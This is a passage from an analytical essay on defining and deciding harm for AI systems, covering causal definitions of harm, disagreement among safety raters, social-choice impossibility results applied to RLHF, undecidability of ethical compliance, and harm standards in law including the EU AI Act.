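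### What an observer can infer about an agent's harm

An outside observer usually has even less information, because the agent's model is hidden. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat an AI agent as if it acted on an internal causal model, and ask what an observer can learn from its behavior about the harm its decisions cause according to that model. They assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people observe it. They measure harm against a baseline decision, as in the 2022 paper, and take utility to be either 0 or 1.

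Their theorem gives an upper and a lower limit for this harm, but the printed formula is wrong. For the risky drug compared with no treatment, it gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5, although the harm is 0.10. The formula actually limits the share of patients who would survive under both options. Their proof correctly identifies the harmed patients as those who would survive under the baseline and die under the decision, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the right limits for that group:

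max(0, r₀ − r) ≤ harm ≤ min(r₀, 1 − r).

Here r is the survival rate under the decision and r₀ is the rate under the baseline. The harmed patients can't outnumber those who would survive under the baseline or those who die under the decision. If more patients would survive under the baseline than under the decision, the number harmed is at least the difference.

With no treatment as the baseline, both drugs have a range of 0 to 0.2, so an observer who knows only the survival rates can't tell which drug kills people who would have lived. An observer can learn even less about fairness from an agent's behavior. Bellot and colleagues also consider how much better or worse an agent expects a person would do if they belonged to a different group, such as another gender. They prove that the range for this gap always has a width of 1, so behavior never rules out that the agent believes its decisions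 are fair.

More data can narrow the range for harm to a single value. Suppose a blood test identifies the robust patients. All of them survive untreated and 80% survive on the risky drug, so both limits are 0.2. The other patients all die untreated, so both limits for them are 0. The average over all patients is exactly 0.10.

A blood test can't determine which baseline to use, however. Suppose an agent withholds treatment and half of its patients die. The harm is 0 if the baseline is no treatment, but between 0.3 and 0.5 if the baseline is the weak drug. An agent that only maximizes survival makes the same decisions whichever baseline the observer uses, so watching it for longer wouldn't help determine the baseline either.

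### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues start from a default utility, d, instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms a person if

1. the outcome is worse for the person than d, and
2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They add a further condition for strict harm: the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

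The definition of causation in condition 2 solves the problem of pre-emption because it lets us hold other facts as they actually were when we test whether one event caused another. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

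The difference affects the 2021 theorem about harm. Suppose that if nobody runs HaltHarm, someone else will release chlorine into the same crowded hall. On the counterfactual account, running HaltHarm never harms the people there. If T stops, they suffer what they would have suffered anyway, and if T runs forever, they are not exposed to the gas. A checker that always answers "harmless" is therefore right about every T. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, HaltHarm harms them exactly when T stops, so whether it harms them is undecidable again.

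The default utility explains why Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so his default is to have none. If Robin were Batman's longtime caddy and received a new set every season, the default would include the clubs, and keeping them would harm him. A customer who leaves no tip likewise harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, extends the definition to measure how much harm is done. If the customary tip is worth 0.2 but the customer can give at most 0.05, a tip of 0.01 causes a harm of 0.04.

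The result also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. It would have hit the other car in 8 seconds, and the manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over. If the only alternative was to drive on, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the collision would have injured him more severely. Bob says he could have steered around the other car if his car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, the car strictly harmed him.

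Under this definition, if survival is the default and all three options are available, each drug harms 16% of its patients, because 20% die and four fifths of those would have survived on the other drug. If the hospital stocks only one drug, the alternative is no treatment, and the figures return to 0% for the weak drug and 10% for the risky one. Richens and colleagues object that doctors don't usually assess a medicine by comparing it with the best available option. A drug that is less effective than another for some patients is less beneficial for them, but doctors wouldn't ordinarily call it harmful.

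They also object that the definition counts people as harming someone even when they could have changed nothing. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper will kill the soldier if the officer tries, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him.

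### Where the value judgments enter

Neither definition produces a verdict from facts alone. The equations of a causal model are factual claims, and a trial or an investigation can show that they are wrong. The other inputs are at least partly judgments about what matters or what people owe each other:

| Choice | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How good each outcome is | Utility function | Utility function |
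| What to compare it with | Default action | Default utility and list of alternatives |
| Which effects of the action count | Chosen causal paths | Definition of causation, applied to the chosen variables |

The baseline often reflects what someone is obliged to do. Richens and colleagues also discuss the golf clubs, and treat not giving them away as the default because the owner has no duty to do so. If she were a shop clerk and the customer had already paid, handing them over would be the default. This fits Raz's view that harm depends on rights and duties. Treating a withheld answer as the baseline, as the Scientist AI guardrail does, is a similar judgment.

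The choice of which causal paths to count can also be a value judgment. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with identical equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before Eve would have stolen two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to keep Eve from torturing him to death. They think that Alice harms Bob in the first case but not, overall, in the second. To get these verdicts, they ignore the effect of Alice's act on Eve in the first case and include it in the second. The equations are the same in both cases, so they can't justify this difference.

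Beckers and colleagues regard such dependence on choices as an advantage. They say that people cannot debate properly until they make the causal structure explicit, and they don't claim to resolve the debate. In one of their examples, an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses a tumor that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with the likely outcome of a doctor's diagnosis. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under the best overall policy, which is to use the system. Both sides can agree about the tumor, the system and the patient's chances, and still disagree about whether each patient is entitled to a diagnosis at least as good as a doctor's.

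A skeptic can reply that this only moves the dispute from "harm" to "default", and that anyone can work backward from the verdict they want. Each side makes the second complaint about the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing causal paths lets a modeler tailor the result too freely. Richens and colleagues object that some default utilities are hard to justify except by the answer they produce. In their example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve replaces it because she feels sorry for him. If the default is the amount Bob started with, the theft did no harm.

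I think the skeptic is right that the formulas don't settle what people are owed, but moving the dispute to the choice of baseline can still be useful. The formulas separate two questions that are mixed together in "Did the car harm Bob?" One is about his reflexes, which a driving simulator might help answer, and the other is whether manufacturers should have to alert drivers. The formulas are a much better check on bias if people choose the baseline before they know whom it will favor. A hospital that commits in advance to "no treatment" as its baseline has to accept that withholding the weak drug harms nobody, and a critic can use that result to argue for a different baseline.

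## When people disagree about which outputs are harmful

A hospital can commit to one baseline, but the people who use a chatbot may judge its replies by different standards. A harm predicate allows only one verdict on each output, and AI developers mostly test their systems as if that verdict existed. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail results. Researchers often get the labels for such tests from a majority vote among a few people, which hides how many disagreed.

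### How far people agree

In 2023 a team mostly from Google published DICES, a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. It keeps every rater's answer and has two parts (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The first has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The second has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 American raters.

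After the researchers removed 19 of those 123 raters for poor work, just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". In-house safety experts also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts were usually stricter. They called a conversation unsafe when the majority called it safe in 30% of the 350 cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

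Researchers later studied who disagrees with whom. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters were in 30 groups of similar size, defined by age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had favored images that earlier raters disagreed about. The differences between groups were small. A woman gave a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. The probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

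Women's higher scores do not seem to come mainly from images that demean women. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of AI-generated images, the gender difference stayed almost the same after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related items.

Results for other traits vary between studies. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, while political views had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexist tweets, found no significant effect of gender or age, but the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5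 times those for a White rater.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Liberals, men and more educated people gave somewhat lower ratings. But the personal traits in the statistical model together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

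Culture has a similarly modest effect. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and their demographics. In six of them, a rater's cultural zone helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics, but on average it explained less than 5% of the remaining differences between raters.

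They also sorted countries into four broad groups by their values and reported that about 10% of items were considered unsafe by exactly one group. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive cultures objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive cultures did. Some of the 10% is probably due to chance, because an item can qualify under the paper's formula if two of three raters in one group call it unsafe and none of three in another group does. Under a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3%.

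People often disagree about harm, but knowing someone's gender, politics or culture doesn't help much in predicting their verdict. Members of the same group also disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity within each gender, ethnic and political group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Careless raters, different readings and different values

Raters may disagree because one clicked without reading, because they understood the text differently, or because they understood it the same way but applied different standards. Only a difference in standards means that they have different harm predicates. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would treat a split vote as uncertainty about one right answer, which makes sense when raters misread the text but not when their values differ.

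The 19 raters removed from DICES were removed for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Checks like these catch the worst carelessness, but Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, attempted this with the same 350 conversations. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from the conversation's content. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, which the instructions neither allowed nor ruled out. The researchers attribute some differences between groups to values. For instance,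 millennials were more likely than older raters to object when the chatbot responded kindly to a flat-Earth believer and then changed the subject.

Rules like these can show that a rater is consistent but not why, because someone who misunderstood the task could give the same labels as someone who thinks a chatbot should never continue a conversation with an abusive user. The researchers acknowledge that the line between ambiguous instructions and different values is blurry. Their 43,050 ratings include those of the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed.

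Another approach is to look at what raters were responding to. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used 20,148 social media posts. Three people labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who agreed. This is evidence against inattention and suggests that raters draw the line for hate at different points. However, they may also have interpreted the same words differently, for example by disagreeing about whether a post was meant as a joke. The researchers also concede that three raters per post are too few to rule out noise.

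In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their disagreements about toxic comments and sorted them into four categories: errors, different answers that were both correct, disagreements that followed from an earlier one about the same comment, and whatever they couldn't explain in these ways. Differences in values would presumably fall into the last category. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a similar scheme by Sandri and colleagues, who distinguished sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the most common cause of disagreement about offensive language.

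Clearer definitions and better training would remove some disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models that read a detailed definition. On the question of intent in conversations about non-violent crime, the people disagreed in about 301 cases per 1,000 and the models in 84. For harassment, the people disagreed in 43 and the models in 38. But language models may agree because they learned from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that people who fully understood the definition would agree.

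None of these methods identifies a difference in values directly. Researchers could test for one better by showing raters some items twice and asking what they take each text to mean before asking whether it is harmful. Raters who change their answers the second time are careless or undecided. If two raters interpret a text the same way and consistently give opposite verdicts, they probably have different standards.

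### Three ways to combine standards

Suppose that careful raters still disagree. Let Hᵢ be the harm predicate of person i, so that Hᵢ(x) is true if person i judges output x harmful. There are three simple ways to combine the predicates of n people into one:

- Under the anyone rule, x is harmful if Hᵢ(x) is true for at least one person.
- Under the majority rule, x is harmful if Hᵢ(x) is true for more than n/2 people.
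- Under the everyone rule, x is harmful if Hᵢ(x) is true for all n people.

Here are the results for three people and four outputs, all in a fixed context:

| Output | Ana | Ben | Carla | Anyone | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to release chlorine into a crowded hall | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Joke insulting a church | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful | harmless |
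| Painkiller dosage table | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| The number 7 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

All three rules give the same result for the chlorine and the 7, because Ana, Ben and Carla agree about them. So the theorem about clear cases holds under each rule. But the rules differ on programs that silently run T on I and then print the joke if T stops. Under the anyone and majority rules, it is undecidable whether such a program does harm, while under the everyone rule none of them does.

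The rules give different results more often as groups grow, and careless rating makes this worse. If each of 104 raters has an independent 1% chance of pressing the wrong button, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^104, or about 65%. The anyone rule would then count about 65% of the outputs that all 104 consider harmless as harmful, and the everyone rule would clear about 65% of the outputs that all 104 consider harmful. These mistakes would hardly ever change a majority vote, but a majority vote also ignores a sincere minority.

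As a compromise, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding each demographic group's extra rules to the majority's rules for unsafe text, so that text counts as unsafe if any group finds it unsafe. This applies the anyone rule to groups, with a majority vote inside each group to limit the effect of individual mistakes. It doesn't help people who are in the minority within their own group, and the small differences between groups suggest that there are many of them.

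How researchers combine ratings also affects the models they train. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, although it may also have given the models more examples.

### If everyone had a say

Fox considers the view that morality is a product of human minds, and remarks that if each human had a say in which machines count as moral, probably no machine would qualify, because people's moral views are incompatible. But Fox then argues that some machines are moral, drawing on Leben's idea that moral theories should be judged by how well they promote cooperation.

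The remark amounts to applying the anyone rule to machines, so that a machine is moral only if nobody objects to anything it does. If no machine meets this standard, being moral is a trivial property and therefore decidable. A checker that always answers "not moral" would always be right, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between machines.

Idle, a program that runs forever on every input and never outputs anything, is a good test of whether the set is really empty. Fox requires a moral machine's outputs to lead to responsible actions, but this applies only when the machine produces an output, so Idle meets the requirement under every standard at once. However, it fails Fox's other requirement, to compute responsibly, because it wastes energy and misses every time limit.

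But another silent program, which erases its input and stops, seems to pass both. By Fox's definition, a machine that stops with a blank tape has produced no output. This program runs quickly and uses few resources, and it has no outputs for anyone to object to. So on the definition as written, the set is not empty, however much people disagree.

The set can be empty only if people can object to silence, and sometimes they would. If the controller of Fox's school bus stays silent, the bus goes over the cliff. In the earlier case of the dying patient, one family objects to any response that reveals her prognosis, and the other objects to any response that doesn't, including silence. When she asks, every program either reveals her prognosis or doesn't, so no program is acceptable to both families. One such question is enough to empty the set, even if people agree about everything else.

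The set can also be empty when nobody disagrees. If everyone required a machine to say correctly whether any given program halts, no machine would pass, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Under the majority rule, the prognosis question no longer rules out every program. If two of three families object to revealing the prognosis, a program that stays silent is acceptable. If some programs pass and others don't, being moral is again a nontrivial property, and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable as long as people judge only outputs and silences. So the trivial result comes from giving every person a veto, not from disagreement alone.

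### A majority that contradicts itself

Majority voting has a different problem when harm has more than one condition. Feinberg's definition requires both a setback to someone's interests and a wrong. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects an applicant without reading her application, and three judges consider whether she was harmed. Judge A thinks she lost a real chance and was treated unfairly. Judge B agrees that she lost a chance, but thinks the company owed her nothing. Judge C thinks that she was treated unfairly, but that she would have been rejected anyway and so lost nothing.

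| | Setback? | Wrongful? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies Feinberg's definition correctly. But the majority finds a setback and finds it wrongful, yet denies that there was a harm.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. For a group of two or more people who judge two separate statements and their combination, no rule can do all of the following:

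- give a result for every combination of consistent individual judgments;
- give every person equal weight;
- treat all statements alike, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way;
- always produce group judgments that are complete and consistent.

The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Every vote in it is two to one, so a rule that gives judges equal weight and treats statements alike must adopt either the majority's answer every time or the minority's answer every time. If it adopts the majority's answers, the group finds a wrongful setback but no harm. If it adopts the minority's, the group finds a harm but neither a setback nor a wrong. Both results contradict the definition.

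A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of these requirements, though the definition of harm doesn't determine which. If the judges vote only on the two conditions and apply the definition to the results, they find that the applicant was harmed, but if they vote directly on whether she was harmed, they find that she wasn't. Either way, they no longer treat all three statements alike. They could also act only when unanimous, but then the group has no view on any of the three.

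Safety ratings can have the same problem. Raters of the 350 DICES conversations answered 16 questions about topics such as bias and misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater as finding a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of them. Suppose one of three raters finds only bias, another only misinformation, and the third only dangerous advice. All three then count as finding the conversation unsafe, although on each question a majority answered "no".

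A checker's verdict can also depend on whether people vote on individual outputs or on whole programs. Suppose a program prints three texts, and each of three judges considers a different one harmful. Each text passes by two votes to one, but all three judges would say the program does harm.

### Arrow's theorem and the training of language models

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, is about rankings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose three people rank three ways of responding to a risky question:

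- Ana prefers a full answer, then an answer with a warning, then a refusal.
- Ben prefers a warning, then a refusal, then a full answer.
- Carla prefers a refusal, then a full answer, then a warning.

The group prefers a full answer to a warning, a warning to a refusal, and a refusal to a full answer, each by two votes to one. These preferences go in a circle, so there is no best response.

Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. He required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). With three or more options, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always determine the group's.

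Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to AI in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023). Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Mishra concludes that any voting rule that meets Arrow's conditions must give one of the people providing feedback all authority over the model. Mishra also cites Amartya Sen's theorem, which implies that a rule can respect the individual rights of at most one person if it accepts every combination of preferences and follows any preference that everyone shares.

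Later researchers mostly accept the theorem and ask which condition to relax. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions. Standard RLHF already violates one of them because, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), its usual training objective ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points for its position in each person's ranking.

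The Borda count has no dictator, but it violates independence. Suppose there are five voters, and a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Three voters rank a full answer first, a warning second and a refusal last. The other two rank a warning first, a refusal second and a full answer last. The warning wins with 7 points to the full answer's 6. If those two voters swap the refusal and the full answer in their rankings, the full answer gets 8 points and beats the warning, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

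*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that classical results are hard to apply to AI because developers set a model's many internal numbers rather than choose from a short list of options. The paper describes models by their effects on people's welfare. It proves that, in this framework, one model can have the same average effect as picking a person at random and following their preferences.

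Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a given joke is harmful. An odd number of people can settle that by majority vote without a circular ranking or a dictator. List and Pettit's theorem does apply to yes-or-no verdicts, but only when they are logically connected, as the verdict on harm is to the verdicts on its two conditions.

### Missing verdicts and missing predictions

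The 2021 theorem assumes that every outcome already has a verdict, and shows that no program can always predict which outcome will occur. List and Pettit's theorem assumes nearly the opposite. The three judges know everything that happened to the applicant and what each judge thinks, but the group still has no consistent verdict that meets the theorem's conditions. They have nothing left to predict, so a halting oracle would not help them.

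Engineers can avoid undecidability by restricting the programs they run or by blocking whatever they can't prove safe, whereas a divided group has to give up a condition that seemed fair, such as equal weight for everyone. Once the group has chosen a rule, that rule defines a harm predicate, and the 2021 proof applies under the same conditions as before.

Both theorems about groups also require a rule that works for every possible combination of views, but real disagreement may be more orderly. Suppose that everyone ranks outputs in the same order of severity and differs only about where harm begins. The anyone rule then uses the lowest threshold in the group, the everyone rule the highest and the majority rule the middle one. All three give a consistent harm predicate. The circle in the Arrow example arises only because Carla likes the middle option least. If everyone had a favorite level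 of caution and liked responses less the further they were from that level, majority voting among three people would produce no circles.

There is some evidence that people rank harms in a similar order of severity. In Muhumuza and colleagues' study, raters who disagreed about hate mostly pointed to the same words. Li and colleagues used a language model to write prompts at eleven levels of harm. People's average ratings rose with the level (a correlation of 0.59), and raters disagreed more at the middle and upper levels than at the bottom.

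But they also found that people who put more weight on authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to unfairness and harm to children. The effects were small, but they suggest that people differ in more than their thresholds. If one person is stricter about sexual content and another is stricter about unfairness, no single order of severity can represent them both, even if each has their own threshold.

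## Harms that exist through law and custom

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells everyone in a town that the local pharmacist poisons her customers. She loses her good name, though nobody touches her or her property. Her good name consists of what other people think of her, and which accusations damage it depends on what those people disapprove of. Defamation is therefore a harm that exists partly because a community recognizes it. The same is true of breach of confidence, which requires a shared understanding of what people must keep to themselves, and of insult, which requires a shared understanding of what expresses contempt.

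A proof can take harms that exist through law and custom as given, just as it can a release of chlorine. But customs change and courts revise the rules, so the judgments about what is harmful that a proof relies on may change too.

### Facts that rest on acceptance

The philosopher John Searle called facts of this kind institutional. They hold because people collectively accept rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the United States, for example, certain pieces of printed paper count as money, and in a company, sending the client list to a stranger counts as a breach of confidence. Brute facts, such as the dose at which a painkiller damages the liver, would hold even if nobody had a view about them.

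People have to accept the rule, but they don't have to notice every case that falls under it. Searle pointed out that a banknote that slips into a crack in the floor of the printing works is still money, although nobody has ever used it or thought about it. Similarly, the accusation against the pharmacist is defamatory because it is false and has ruined her name, even if the whole town believes it and so nobody there considers it defamatory. So everyone can be wrong about a particular case, even when the harm exists only through their own practices.

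These harms are also real. The pharmacist has lost customers, even though her reputation consists of other people's opinions. Some practices are arbitrary, such as driving on the left, since driving on the right would work just as well. Others have good reasons behind them. Doctors keep patients' secrets because patients who expected gossip would hide their symptoms. People can also argue that a practice overlooks a harm. Until 1991, English courts accepted that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Wives were already suffering from these rapes before judges abolished the rule and made them a crime.

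The 2021 theorem applies to these harms too. If we change HaltHarm's second instruction so that it publishes the false accusation, and people in the town read it and their practices stay the same, then the program defames the pharmacist if and only if T stops.

### Brennan's argument about ethical norms

Some lawmakers hope to write down ethical norms and require AI systems to follow them. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, asks whether a developer or regulator could determine in advance that a system "will consistently generate output that conforms to a desired ethical norm". In this framing, a norm is a test that each output passes or fails, and a system complies if every output passes.

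Brennan argues from the halting problem that no algorithm can reliably decide compliance for all AI systems on every allowed input, though one can for some systems on some inputs. *Impossibility Results for Online Verification* (2021) considers robots that must obey law or ethics, and points out that Rice's theorem would make their compliance undecidable if they were ordinary programs, but a robot keeps receiving inputs and always acts within a finite time. Acting within a finite time doesn't by itself make compliance decidable, as the always-stopping program Delayed showed.

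Brennan doubts that the legal system can fill the gap. It is unclear which rules should determine liability for AI systems and how they would work in concrete cases, and current legal proposals may themselves fail the ethical norm of explicability that they would impose on AI. Brennan also worries that the law would be ineffective against a superintelligence that no ethical norms restrain.

Unlike a checker, a judge usually sees a case after the program has run, so she doesn't have to predict whether T will stop. She decides whether the output broke the norm and who should pay. Her ruling resolves uncertainty about the norm, but it doesn't solve the problem of prediction. The prospect of paying damages may make developers more careful, but a judgment comes too late to protect the people in the hall with the chlorine.

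The proof for Brennan's question needs only one clear violation of the "desired ethical norm" and one way of complying with it, as in the 2021 proof. The norm can leave all other cases undecided, even though the question takes it as given, which suggests that somebody has to settle it before the proof can start.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Every norm leaves some cases undecided. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" to mean that no definition covers every possible situation. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody had such a creature in mind.

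Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can reduce vagueness by making a rule more exact, for instance by ruling that an hour of queasiness is a harm and anything less is not. But open texture remains, because people can't write rules for situations that nobody has thought of, so even an exact definition may fail to cover a new one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but its makers may never have considered an electric toy car. Hart thought they also had no settled aim for such a case, because they had not weighed the quiet of the park against the pleasure of children playing with the toy. A judge has to make that choice for them, and the question has no complete legal answer until the judge rules.

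Ronald Dworkin disagreed with Hart. He held that judges in hard cases look for the answer that best fits the principles behind the existing law, and that there is almost always one to find. *Impossibility Results for Online Verification* attributes a similar view of ethics to Kant, for whom every moral problem has only one correct resolution, and calls ethics on this view "decidable". But a question with one correct answer in every case can still be undecidable in the technical sense, so a checker of legal compliance might be impossible even if Dworkin was right. If Hart was right, there is no correct verdict on the toy car for a checker to find before the ruling, so the case falls outside the promise in a promise problem.

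Chatbots have already produced cases of this kind. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which judges had developed as a legal concept for people who speak and print. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader who saw ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact.

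Lawmakers sometimes respond by rewriting the rules. In November 2026 the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed replacing the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive predates influencer marketing, in-app purchases and an economy built on data and attention. It uses broad principles so that it can cover practices nobody had listed. An official review found that this approach still worked but had left gaps and legal uncertainties. A broad standard covers more unforeseen cases than a precise one, but people have to wait for a ruling to learn what it requires.

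### A harm predicate with a date

Let Hₜ(x) be true if outcome x is harmful under the laws and customs in force on date t. H₂₀₂₆ and H₂₀₃₆ may then be different predicates.

The theorem about TwoActs uses only two facts about H₂₀₂₆, that it counts releasing the chlorine as harmful and showing the 7 as not harmful. If H₂₀₃₆ agrees with H₂₀₂₆ on both acts, the same proof works in 2036, even if many other verdicts have changed. If only one of the two verdicts changes, the proof needs a new pair of acts. Two sharpenings of a vague word can likewise differ widely and still share their clear cases.

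A proof that a program is safe depends on many more verdicts than an impossibility theorem does. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot can give only 10,000 standard replies, and its makers have proved this and checked that each reply is harmless under H₂₀₂₆. Their conclusion carries over to 2036 only if all 10,000 replies are still harmless. If each reply had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of changing its status in a given year, the probability that all of them kept their status that year would be about 37%. For two fixed acts, it would be 99.98%. A change in standards is therefore much more likely to overturn a proof of safety than an impossibility theorem.

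The makers' proof that the chatbot gives only those 10,000 replies would still be valid, though, because it doesn't depend on what counts as harm. They would only have to check the replies again, and a lawyer could do that without reading any code.

The undecidability proof makes one strong assumption about time. Suppose a program runs T and then, if T stops, publishes an insult to the king, in a country where insulting the king is a crime until the end of next year. If people judge each act by the law in force when it happens, the expiry date works like any other time limit and makes it decidable whether the program does harm. The original proof needs the law to last forever, or people to go on judging by today's standard after the law has changed, and in either case the question is undecidable.

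People also have to choose which date's law to use. A new statute usually applies only to later conduct, so the relevant date is that of the act. When a court decides an unforeseen case, it applies its answer to something that has already happened, so the relevant date is that of the judgment.

### Whether harm has widened

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had broadened many of their concepts of harm, a trend he called concept creep. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Some concepts had spread to new kinds of cases. "Bullying" once referred mostly to children at school, but researchers now also apply it to adults at work. Other concepts had spread to milder cases, as when "trauma" came to include less extreme events.

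Later tests partly supported him. Naomi Baes, Haslam and colleagues reported in 2023 that the words around "trauma" in psychology abstracts had become less severe since 1970, as downward creep would predict. But a related team found that the words around "anxiety" and "depression" had become more severe, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These studies also measure how authors use a word, which may change even if what people blame each other for stays the same.

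In experiments published in 2018, David Levari and colleagues showed participants a long series of dots, from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began calling some purple dots blue. The same happened when participants looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. If people who rate AI outputs do the same, then as a model improves they may start to mark milder outputs as harmful, even though their values have not changed.

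What counts as harm sometimes narrows as well as widens, so verdicts of "harmful" and "harmless" can both become outdated. New York courts used to treat a false statement that someone was gay as so damaging that the person could sue without proving any financial loss. In 2012 an appeals court in the state ended that rule because public attitudes had changed. A filter built on the older cases would now rate such statements as more harmful than the courts do.

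### "Significant harm" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans a harm without defining it. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", either through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

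The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) acknowledge that the Act does not define significant harm. Instead, they list factors to consider: the harm's severity, context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. The Commission derived this list by analogy with other EU law. It cites two judgments about protected habitats, one on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other on a road near Galway in Ireland, and applies ideas from them to AI systems such as manipulative chatbots.

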